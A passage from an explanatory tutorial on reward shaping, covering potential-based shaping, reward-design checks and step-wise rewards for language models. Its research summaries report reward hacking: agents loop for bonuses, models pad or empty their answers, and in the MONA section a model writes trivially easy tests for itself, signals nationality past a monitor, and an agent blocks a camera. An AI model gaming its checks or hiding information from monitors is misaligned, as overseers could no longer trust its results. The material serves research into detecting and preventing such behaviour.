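When each step had a reward of −1 instead, the matching constant was about −20 for γ = 0.95. Because the potential has to return to 0 at the end of an episode, any ending brought a reward of about 20, including the cut-off after 250 steps. Some of the five runs learned quickly, but others kept returning to the place where an earlier episode had been cut off.

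A deep Q-network was also sensitive to the constant. On Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley and each step earns a reward of −1, a constant that added 1 to each step's reward worked best. On Cart Pole, where each step of balancing a pole earns a reward of 1, the agent performed close to zero with constants that raised the reward further.

A potential that rises gradually causes another difficulty. When potentials are positive, shaping penalises a move that raises the potential by less than a fraction (1 − γ)/γ of its current value. For γ = 0.9 this fraction is 11%, so a move that raises the potential from 2 to 2.1 gets a shaping reward of −0.11 even though it is progress. Müller and Kudenko recommend potentials that grow exponentially, so that each step raises the potential by a large enough fraction of its current value.

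When several agents learn at once, their early behaviour can affect the final result. Potential-based shaping preserves the *Nash equilibria*, the combinations of policies in which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. But Devlin and Kudenko point out that it can change which equilibrium the agents reach.

### Straight lines, shortest paths and lava

Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured how much the choice of potential matters. They ran 160 training runs on two tasks, each on a grid of 9 by 9 squares where a barrier with a single opening separates the agent from the goal. The barrier is a wall in SimpleCrossing and a line of lava in LavaCrossing, where stepping into the lava ends the episode with no reward. The agent has no memory and sees only an area of 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 squares around itself.

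The agent learned with PPO, a policy-gradient method, rather than Q-learning, and the program rescaled the rewards during training, so Wiewiora's equivalence holds at best approximately. The telescoping argument still applies because it concerns the rewards along a path, not how the agent learns from them.

One potential was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, and another was minus the length of the shortest path around obstacles. Both were scaled to −1 at the start. As a control, some agents received a bonus whenever the straight-line potential rose and no penalty when it fell. The table gives the results for LavaCrossing, with ten runs in each cell. Success is the average success rate over all of training, and deaths are the share of episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps.

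| Reward | Success, 7×7 view | Success, 5×5 view | Early deaths, 7×7 view | Early deaths, 5×5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 56% | 44% | 22.5% | 18.7% |
| Straight-line potential | 45% | 45% | 53.3% | 58.2% |
| Shortest-path potential | 84% | 79% | 28.9% | 43.0% |
| Bonus without penalty | 0% | not tested | 7.7% | not tested |

The shortest-path potential helped with both views, although its improvement over the task reward alone was only just significant for the larger one. Without shaping, the agents mostly failed because they could not find the opening, and the shortest path leads through it. The straight-line potential, which ignores the barrier, gave no clear benefit.

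It also more than doubled the early deaths, and the rule about terminal states helps explain why. The potentials are negative, but lava is a terminal state, so its potential is 0. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava earns an immediate shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Over a whole episode, dying and reaching the goal earn the same discounted shaping reward, so dying is never the best policy, but an untrained agent hasn't learned this yet. On a physical robot, deaths during training could matter as much as the final policy.

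All 20 runs with the one-sided bonus failed, ten on each task, and the agents looped in almost every episode. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares takes six actions, including the turns, and is worth up to about 2.0 in discounted bonuses, which is comparable to the return for reaching the goal. The bonus carried the same information about distance as the straight-line potential, so the failures were due to the missing penalty.

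On SimpleCrossing with the larger view, shaping had little room to help because agents already averaged 89% without it. With the smaller view, the straight-line potential lowered the average from 94% to 82%, and 3 of the 10 runs with the shortest-path potential never learned the task. In those runs, an episode of looping until the time limit collected more undiscounted reward than a successful one, about 2.6 against 2.1. This seemed to have the same cause as the 0.2 reward for standing still in the shifted corridor, namely that a negative potential adds a small reward for every step spent away from the goal.

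Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this explanation by adding 1 to the potential, which turned the small reward for standing still into a small penalty. Two of 10 runs still never learned, so that reward cannot be the whole explanation. They suggest that an agent with such a narrow view may be unable to estimate values that depend on its position in the whole grid, or that the rescaling of rewards may be the cause, but they tested neither idea. The experiments covered only two small tasks and one setting of PPO, so they do not show how often a Q-learning agent would get stuck in the same way.

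## Checking whether the agent has learned the intended task

An agent can earn a high shaped return without doing the task, because looping at the key can earn more than leaving. The designer can check for such problems by working through the rewards on paper before training, reading the training log, and testing the finished agent.

### Before training: rank a few imagined behaviours

The designer lists a few things the agent might do, ranks them by preference and calculates the shaped return of each. If the returns are in a different order, the reward is faulty, whatever algorithm the agent uses.

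Suppose the corridor has a trapdoor in s0, and the designer adds a bonus of 1 each time the agent picks up the key and a penalty of 0.1 for every move. The table gives the shaped returns from s0.

| Behaviour | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | No discounting, limit of 100 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish: go straight out | 6.34 | 9.91 | 10.4 |
| Loop: pick up the key again and again | 3.74 | 39.7 | 40 |
| Wait: stay in s0 | −1 | −10 | −10 |
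| Fail early: drop through the trapdoor | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Finishing ranks first only with γ = 0.9. The order of the last two rows also matters if falling would damage a robot. The designer would then prefer that it wait, but the step penalty makes falling the better choice in every column. An agent that has not yet learned to reach the exit might therefore learn to fall.

This check covers only the listed behaviours. Looping until just before the 100-move limit and then leaving earns 48, more than any behaviour in the table.

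Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied the same check to published research. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied 10 closely, usually with help from the researchers who wrote them. They assumed that everyone would prefer a car that stays parked to one that crashes halfway to its destination. They could calculate the returns for both cars under nine of the ten reward functions, and the crashing car had the higher return under seven.

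Knox and colleagues also calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return under each reward. Suppose a safe trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and crashing halfway earns −90. The returns are then equal if nine trips in ten are safe. With trips of 10 km, that is one crash every 95 km, since the car covers half the distance on the trip that ends in a crash. Even for the strictest of the nine rewards, the rate was 2,000 times their estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety is the wrong standard.

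If a designer worries that a realistic crash penalty would teach an untrained agent never to move, Knox and colleagues suggest starting training with a smaller penalty and raising it to the full value as the agent improves. The task reward itself keeps the realistic penalty.

Software can do some of this comparison. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a metric for how well a reward's ranking of behaviours matches a person's, but warns that the metric can mislead if the person's stated preferences differ from their real ones. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark of systems that use language models to write and revise rewards, describes the CARD method. Before training on a new reward, CARD checks whether that reward ranks successful past attempts above failed ones.

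### During training: log each part of the reward separately

The log should include the share of episodes that complete the task, the return from each reward component, the number of visits to each stage and the length of each episode. The completion rate is useful because the agent does not learn from it, as with the hidden score in the boat-race grid.

The log below is invented. The corridor has no trapdoor or step penalty, the agent earns a bonus of 1 every time it picks up the key, γ = 0.99, and an episode lasts at most 100 moves. Each row gives undiscounted averages per episode, so the return from the key equals the average number of times the agent picks it up.

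| Episodes trained | Shaped return | From the exit | From the key | Completions | Door openings | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.0 | 9.3 | 4.7 | 93% | 2.8 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 21.1 | 7.1 | 14.0 | 71% | 2.1 | 58 |
| 2,000 | 31.8 | 3.8 | 28.0 | 38% | 1.2 | 79 |
| 4,000 | 47.4 | 0.4 | 47.0 | 4% | 0.2 | 98 |

The trained agent gets out in 4% of episodes, while the untrained agent, which chooses each move by coin toss, gets out in 93%. Yet the shaped return more than triples, so a plot of it alone would suggest that training is going well. The trained agent picks up the key 47 times per episode and rarely opens the door, so it must be moving back and forth between s1 and s2. If it were failing early, episodes would be short, and if it were waiting, it would seldom pick up the key.

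From s0, the discounted return is 31.5 for looping until the time limit and 10.5 for going straight out. The problem is therefore the reward, so replacing the bonus with a potential-based one would help, but training longer would not.

Knox and colleagues suggest a similar test for any suspicious habit in a recorded episode. The designer changes the episode as little as possible to remove the habit, then compares the returns of the two versions. A loophole is likely if the worse behaviour has the higher return. In the corridor, one extra loop at the key lowers the return from 6.80 to 6.41 with γ = 0.9, but raises it from 10.50 to 11.28 with γ = 0.99.

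Published work often leaves out the information needed for these checks. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 driving papers used shaping rewards, such as a reward for staying near the centre of the lane. They studied eight of those 13 closely. None of the eight explained which part of the reward was shaping, and only three reported the return. In most of the eight, readers could not tell how much poor learning and how much the reward contributed to frequent collisions.

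### After training: read the Q-values and change the conditions

The most informative Q-values are those just before and after a stage change. In s2, where the agent has just picked up the key, "forward" should have a higher Q-value than "back". The table shows three possible results with γ = 0.9 and a repeatable bonus.

| Bonus | "Forward" in s2 | "Back" in s2 | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.29 | 6.80 | Correct, but with a small margin |
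| 1 | 0 | 4.74 | The agent has never tried "forward" here |
| 2 | 7.67 | 9.47 | The reward makes looping the best policy |

An agent that loops because it has never tried "forward" needs more exploration, not a different reward. The margin is useful even when the order is right. The bonus of 1 has reduced it from 1.39 to 0.49, so a slightly larger bonus or noise in the estimates could reverse the order. Values from a neural network are less reliable, so the designer should compare them with the returns the agent actually gets from those states.

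Next, the designer runs the agent with learning turned off and scores it by the task reward alone, without the shaping reward. This can expose problems that don't show up in the completion rate. In the corridor with the open window, an agent trained with a one-time key bonus of 3 always gets out, but its task return is low because it takes the slower route.

The designer can also continue training without the shaping reward to see whether the behaviour lasts. If the shaping was potential-based, the program should first add Φ(s) to every estimate in each state s, because shaping lowered the estimates by that amount. Suppose the potential of s2 was 3. Without the correction, the first new target for going forward from s1 would be 0.9 × (7.29 − 3) = 3.86. "Back" is worth 5.31 in s1, so the agent might turn back for a while even though nothing is wrong with the task reward.

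The last check is to retrain with a different discount factor or time limit, because either can change which policy is best. If doubling the time limit doubles the length of successful episodes, the agent is probably using the extra time to collect bonuses.

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) shows how much such changes can matter. Its experiment uses a grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it becomes thirsty again at random. Its task is to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. A reward function for this task has four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

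Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 such reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did the task during training. When they changed γ or the learning rate and ranked the functions again, the correlation between the rankings was only 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With one function, the agent was not hungry for about 94,000 of its 400,000 training steps with γ = 0.8, but for only about 13,000 with γ = 0.99. These results show that a reward function that works with one setting may fail with another. However, because the scores cover all of training, they do not distinguish slow learning from learning the wrong behaviour.

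### How experts design rewards

Most designers adjust the reward until the agent behaves well. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had done this, as had 92% of the 24 practitioners in a survey by Booth and colleagues. Trial and error can remove obvious loops, but it can also fit the reward to one algorithm, one set of parameters or one length of training.

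Booth and colleagues watched 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning design a reward for the food-and-water task. Seventeen were doctoral students, and the rest were mostly master's students and advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, with a bonus payment for the best-performing agents.

Twenty-five of the 30 participants submitted a reward whose best policy was correct when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 submitted one whose best policy was still correct when they were as far apart as possible. A designer who tested only an easy layout could therefore have missed the fault. Almost all participants (97%) used shaping, although every available algorithm could learn the task without it.

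Most participants (83%) chose reward values by judging how good each state was. One gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy under these rewards is to stay by the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 on most steps, even though the ranking may seem reasonable. The participant made the same mistake as a designer who rewards the corridor agent for every step it spends beside the exit. Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards add up over time or that the number of visits to a state matters.

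Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in the easy layouts. For 15 of them (68%), a reward they had tried earlier did much better than the submitted one with at least one of three standard algorithms. The test did not account for the algorithm and settings each participant had chosen, so the submitted reward may still have been the best for those choices. The study also covered only one small task. Booth and colleagues recommend defining one reward to state the task and a second, adjustable one to help the agent learn it.

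### Faults that appear when the agent improves

A reward that passes every test with a weak agent can still fail with a stronger one. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt studied this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), using four simulated settings: road traffic, a response to Covid-19, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine deliberately imperfect rewards, trained agents on them with actor-critic methods rather than Q-learning, and scored the agents by a separate true reward.

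In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The true reward favoured short journeys, but the agent learned from a reward for high average speed. Agents with small neural networks merged and slowed the traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the slip road. This raised the average speed, because most cars were already on the motorway, but left the car's passengers stuck.

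As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine imperfect rewards. For four of the five, the fall was sudden and came with a change in behaviour like that of the stopped car. Pan and colleagues chose the faults themselves, so five in nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary rewards fail. But the experiments show why a designer should repeat the checks after enlarging the network or training for longer. In Riverraid, both rewards rose at first, but further training on the imperfect reward then lowered the true one.

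A high correlation between the two rewards did not prevent training on one from lowering the other. In most cases, the rewards were positively correlated across a given agent's attempts, even where this happened.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without using the true reward, by measuring how much an agent's actions differed from those of a trusted agent. They tested several versions of this detector on five tasks, and each version did little better than guessing on at least one of them. On those tasks, it rated a bad policy as more different from the trusted agent than an acceptable policy less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Comparison with a trusted agent could therefore supplement a direct measure of success but not replace it.

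### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now write reward functions, and the same checks can guide their revisions. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, mainly on multi-stage grid tasks such as DoorKey, where the agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. The agents learned with PPO rather than Q-learning.

Rewards that a model wrote in a single attempt had two common faults. The first was *reward flooding*, in which small rewards at every step outweigh the reward for finishing. One function gave 0.02 for each forward move, and the agent walked in circles and completed about 5% of episodes. The second was that the reward function did not match the environment, for instance because it mixed up the numbers that stand for actions. Less often, the shaping rewards were too small to have any effect.

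The procedure for finding and correcting these faults has four steps:

1. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5 in the main experiments, writes a reward function from a description of the task.
2. An agent trains on it for 500 episodes, and a program records the average shaped return and the success rate.
3. The program warns of possible reward hacking if the return is above 0.5 and the success rate below 20%. It warns of weak shaping if the return is below 0.1 and the success rate below 10%.
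4. The model receives its code, the results and any warnings, and revises the function.

The cycle runs up to three times and stops early if the success rate reaches 95%. A new agent then trains for 3,000 episodes on the final function. In the invented corridor log, the hacking warning would appear only in the last row, although completions had been falling since the first row. A designer should therefore watch the trend in completions as well as a fixed threshold.

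The table gives average success rates over ten runs. "Revised" means the full procedure.

| Task | No shaping | Single attempt | Revised | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8 × 8 grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

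The procedure helped most on tasks with keys and doors. On LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did best without any shaping.

It is less clear that the diagnosis caused the improvement, because the revising model also received a general list of faults to avoid. When Wang and colleagues removed both the list and the warnings, the success rate on KeyCorridor was 11.5%. With the list but no warnings it was 70.7%, so most of the gain seems to have come from the list. They then compared revision with a single attempt that used the same list and a full description of the environment, testing three language models on two tasks. Revision had the higher average in five of six comparisons, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A method that generated two functions, kept the better one and revised it without warnings did about as well.

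The warnings could also be wrong. In a small test with three runs per setting, success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100% when Wang and colleagues switched off the hacking warning. The warnings were systematically wrong on two simulated running and hopping tasks, which have no definition of success. The program recorded a success rate of zero every time and reported hacking, so the model removed useful parts of the reward. Comparing return with success is therefore meaningful only if the task has a valid measure of success.

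Even an established measure can be faulty. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched recordings of agents trained on rewards from language models. Of 67 learned policies, 9 earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling, but the raters judged all 9 unnatural. The researchers then hand-wrote simple policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these earned about as much, so the fault was in the benchmark's reward and not in the training.

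Two raters is a small number, and video does not show everything. In a simulated care task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* points out that contact force is hard to see, so a designer who relies on recordings also needs to log the physical quantities that matter.

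## The same problem when language models are rewarded step by step

A language model solving a long maths problem writes many steps of reasoning before it answers, and a program can usually check only the answer. This is a multi-stage task with a delayed reward, like the corridor. The state is the question plus everything the model has written so far, an action is the next step, and the episode ends with the answer. Because the state contains the whole text, it includes every completed stage, unlike the hallway agent's state, which left one out. A model that uses tools, such as a web browser, has the same problem over several *turns*. In each turn it writes a command and receives a result, and the reward may come only after the last turn.

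A *process reward model* is a second model that scores each step, so that the language model gets feedback before the end. Either people or a program can label the steps in its training data as right or wrong. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a program that had a language model complete each partial solution eight times, and labelled the latest step correct if any completion reached the right answer. Such a label records whether success is still possible, so the score is more like the value of a state than a reward for an action. Adding up these scores is therefore similar to rewarding the corridor agent for every step it spends near the exit.

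### Why most of this training uses policy gradients

Q-learning has to find the highest Q-value among the next actions. If an action is a whole sentence, there are far too many to compare. If it is a single *token*, a word or piece of a word, the program can compare them all, but it must then pass the reward back through thousands of actions. Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, tried a token-level deep Q-network on language tasks and could not get it to score above zero. On one task, another token-level value method took more than ten days to converge, while imitating the best attempts took less than one day.

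A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so it is a policy that policy-gradient methods can adjust directly. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), for example, the model wrote 16 answers of up to 32,768 tokens for each question. The training method, GRPO, makes answers more probable if they score above the group's average. If correctness is the only reward and all 16 answers are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question. This happens 44% of the time for a question the model gets right one time in twenty, so finding the first reward is still a separate problem.

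Results about which behaviour earns the highest return carry over from Q-learning to language models, because they don't depend on how the agent learns. One is that repeatable bonuses can make it best for the agent to loop, collecting the same bonus again and again. Another is the theorem that potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. Loops are a greater danger with language models because their training often has no discounting, so a delayed reward keeps its full value.

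Results about the Q-learning update do not carry over to language models trained with policy gradients. These include the findings that reward moves back one state per episode, that taking a maximum causes overestimates, and that shaping is equivalent to changing the initial estimates. A policy-gradient method that uses full returns can credit every step as soon as the answer is known. But it credits the useless steps in a correct answer as much as the useful ones, and many answers are needed to average out this error.

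### Step scores that led to repetition

Gao and colleagues used PPO to train a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, with a reward for correct answers plus the sum of the step scores. The model learned to pad its solutions with short, useless steps, and eventually with single words and emoji. In one solution, steps that contained little more than "ready" or "nothing" scored 0.12 and 0.13. Because even these low scores were positive, they added to the return, which reached 146. In the main experiments, a correct answer earned 5, so 39 steps at 0.13 each would have added more reward than a correct answer. Neither penalising length nor averaging the scores reliably prevented this.

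Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies. *Clip* subtracts a threshold from every score and replaces any positive result with 0. With a threshold of 0.9, a useless step that scores 0.13 receives a reward of -0.77. *Delta* gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step. The second-to-last step keeps its whole score, and the final step gets only the reward for a correct answer.

Delta resembles potential-based shaping because both use differences that cancel when added up, but they subtract in opposite directions. Suppose the first three steps of a four-step solution score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. For potential-based shaping without discounting, let the potential after each of these steps equal that step's score, and let the potential be 0 at the start and the end.

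| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Final step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta reward | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Delta total from this step on | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Potential-based reward | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Potential-based total from this step on | 0 | −0.9 | −0.8 | −0.6 |

With potential-based shaping, the model's choice of a step cannot affect the total shaping reward from that step on, but with Delta it can, because that total is the step's own score. Each step is in effect trained on its own score plus the reward for a correct answer, without later steps' scores. Delta therefore stops the model from accumulating scores but can still change which step it prefers. At the weights in the main experiments, the model would choose a step that scores 0.3 higher even if it lowered the chance of a correct answer by up to 6 percentage points. An extra step before the final one also still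 earns its own score. Applying Clip first removes the incentive to add such steps, since no score is then above 0.

The table shows accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% |
| Correct answers only | 30.6% |
| Correct answers and step scores | 11.2% |
| Same, with Clip | 30.3% |
| Same, with Delta | 30.7% |
| Same, with both | 31.4% |

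The 11.2% figure is from the first of five rounds of training, because accuracy fell severely later. The remedies prevented the collapse, but the step scores then added little. Across six models, using step scores with both remedies changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.9 points compared with rewarding correct answers alone. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists Clip and Delta among the ways to prevent repetition and excessive length.

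Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, use a language model's scores as an actual potential. The model sets subgoals for a separate agent and scores its progress from 0 to 1. They argue that even badly wrong scores cannot change the best policy, and confirm this on a task with three states. However, their formula scores the states before and after each move against the old subgoal. When the subgoal changes, the next move starts from a different score, so the terms no longer cancel. If a finished subgoal scores 1 and the next one starts at 0, the agent keeps a bonus for each subgoal it finishes. Scoring the new state against the new subgoal would restore the guarantee. Hounwanou and colleagues do not claim that their method learns faster than others.

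### Taking the minimum instead of the sum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, attribute the problem to adding up the scores. If a step's value is the sum of all scores from that step on, a model can raise that value by writing more of whatever scores well. They replaced the sum with the lowest score from that step on. Steps after the worst one get 0, because they cannot affect the lowest score.

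Suppose a model plans a solution, makes an error, and then continues correctly from the wrong number:

| Step | Score | Value as a sum | Value as a minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| Error | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Continuation | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The sum gives the plan a positive value even though the answer is wrong. If the model adds another planning step with a score of 0.8, the first step's value rises to 1.3 under the sum but stays at −0.6 under the minimum. In a real solution with a wrong answer, the first planning step had a value of 2.54 under the sum and −0.14 under the minimum. Models trained with the sum learned to plan without solving the problem.

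The change requires no new training algorithm. The program multiplies each score r by a weight,

exp(−r/T) / (sum of exp(−r/T) over all steps),

and then adds up the results as usual. A small T puts almost all the weight on the lowest score. With T = 0.1, the value Cheng and colleagues used, the scores in the example become 0, −0.6 and 0 to two decimal places, and adding them up from each step on gives the last column.

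They trained three models with policy gradients. The table gives average scores on five maths benchmarks, using the best version of each model saved during training.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| Correct answers only | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| Step scores only, minimum | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| Step scores, minimum, plus known answers for a tenth of the problems | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

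With the sum, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average was around 30, well below the model's starting average. With the minimum, models that received step scores needed about 30% as many training steps to match the accuracy of models rewarded only for correct answers. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the combined reward leads by 5 points, mostly because of one benchmark, AMC23. Without AMC23, the averages are about 46.0 and 45.3. On the other two models, the combined reward leads by roughly 3 to 4 points with or without AMC23.

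Using the minimum step score as the reward also has a loophole, because removing a step can raise the minimum, while adding one never can. In every run that used step scores alone, the model eventually learned to write almost nothing. In one such run, step scores rose at training step 270 while correct answers fell sharply, and responses included "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" and empty text. The process reward model reads from left to right, so it gave these openings high scores before it could process the rest of the response and detect that the solution was missing. Using known answers to check a tenth of the problems prevented this, because an empty response then earned nothing on those problems.

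Checking answers isn't a complete safeguard either. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores, training collapsed at step 365. Just before the collapse, the model had begun producing long, repetitive responses that the answer checker accepted as correct, and these became dominant within only five updates.

Gao and colleagues found that step scores added less than a point, while Cheng and colleagues found larger gains with far fewer known answers. The two studies used different models, algorithms and sources of step labels, so the minimum may not explain the difference. According to Cheng and colleagues, the developers of DeepSeek-R1 counted process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts. Gao and colleagues always included a reward for correct answers, so neither study shows that step scores are safe on their own.

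### Carrying credit across turns

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO discard their data after each update. This is practical for maths problems, where a model can easily write thousands of answers, but not when each turn involves a website or a person. ArCHer therefore learns values for whole turns and uses policy gradients only within a turn. If a conversation has 20 turns of 64 tokens, credit has to pass back through 20 steps instead of 1,280.

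The turn-level part resembles Q-learning in that it reuses stored experience, bootstraps from the next turn, and keeps two sets of estimates to limit overestimation. But its target uses the average value of the turns the current model would write, not the maximum over all possible turns. Its estimates serve as the reward for training the model token by token. In the analysis by Zhou and colleagues, token-level estimates have a worst-case error γ√L times as large as turn-level estimates, where L is the number of tokens per turn. For γ = 0.95 and L = 64, this is a factor of 7.6.

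One test was Twenty Questions, where the model must guess one of 157 words and receives −1 for each turn until it succeeds. PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to reach an average return just above −17, while ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000. ArCHer did better than the other methods on four of the five tasks and matched the best of them on the easiest. Most of the experiments used GPT-2, a very small model by later standards, and the main comparisons had only three runs per method.

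The results also varied between versions of ArCHer. When learning from a fixed set of recorded games, one version scored −14.1, compared with −15.4 for imitating the best games. Another scored −20, meaning it never guessed the word.

*Digi-Q* (2025) applies a similar idea to agents that operate Android devices. It uses a learned Q-function to rank several candidate actions, then trains the policy towards the best one. The earlier method DigiRL learns values only for states and relies on actual returns, so it can evaluate only actions the current policy has taken. *Digi-Q* suggests that learned Q-values help the agent combine useful parts of imperfect attempts.

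A simpler approach changes the reward for the whole conversation. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025), a correct answer on turn t earns γᵗ, which shrinks with each turn, and the model loses reward for repeating answers. Without the decay, guessing until an answer was right would earn as much as solving the problem on the first turn.

### Stopping credit between steps

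Carrying credit across turns is useful only if the final reward is trustworthy. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) considers the case where an early step can set up a later one to earn reward dishonestly. Its method trains each step only on its immediate reward plus an *approval* score, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. No reward from later steps flows back, which is equivalent to setting γ to 0 in Q-learning, so any foresight comes from the overseer.

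MONA removes the incentive for reward hacking that takes several steps, but not for hacking that takes one. Suppose the corridor has a repeatable key bonus and the overseer's approval is 0.9 times the true task value of the next state. In s2, going forward earns 7.29 and going back earns 5.905. The bonus for picking up the key again would arrive one move later, so it does not count, and the agent goes forward however large the bonus is. But if the agent can wait beside the exit for a reward of c per step, waiting earns c + 9 and leaving earns 10. It therefore waits when c exceeds 1, as an ordinary agent with γ = 0.9 would.

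Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three environments, giving MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning the same rewards:

- In a programming task, a language model writes tests and then code, and most of its reward comes from passing its own tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. With MONA, it earned less reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.
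- In a loan task, a model rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality and then decides from the rewritten version. The data are rigged so that nationality always predicts the correct decision. With ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through the tone of its summary without alerting a monitor. With MONA, changing the nationality had no effect on the decision, and the model scored about as well as it could without that information.
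- In a grid world, an agent earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees this. The ordinary agent blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes. The MONA agent pushed in one, as intended.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives results for PPO-trained agents in the grid world. The figures come from data the MONA team released, and Heath did not repeat those training runs. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent cheated in no episodes and did the task as intended in 99.9%.

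The approval must not depend on what happens after the step. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model complete the task, and used its result in place of the overseer's judgement. The model again learned to signal nationality, this time to the copy. An overseer who judges by results can therefore reintroduce the problem that MONA was meant to remove.

Training with MONA misses good strategies that the overseer cannot foresee. Farquhar and colleagues say it would probably not have found AlphaGo's move 37. MONA also does not prevent one-step tricks, such as writing code that contains the expected test outputs. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025 for these reasons, and because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

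It also needs good approval scores, which may be hard to obtain. Heath replaced the ideal overseer in the grid world with simple classifiers trained on examples. The best agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings were run only once. Heath warns that the agent may simply not have learned enough to cheat.
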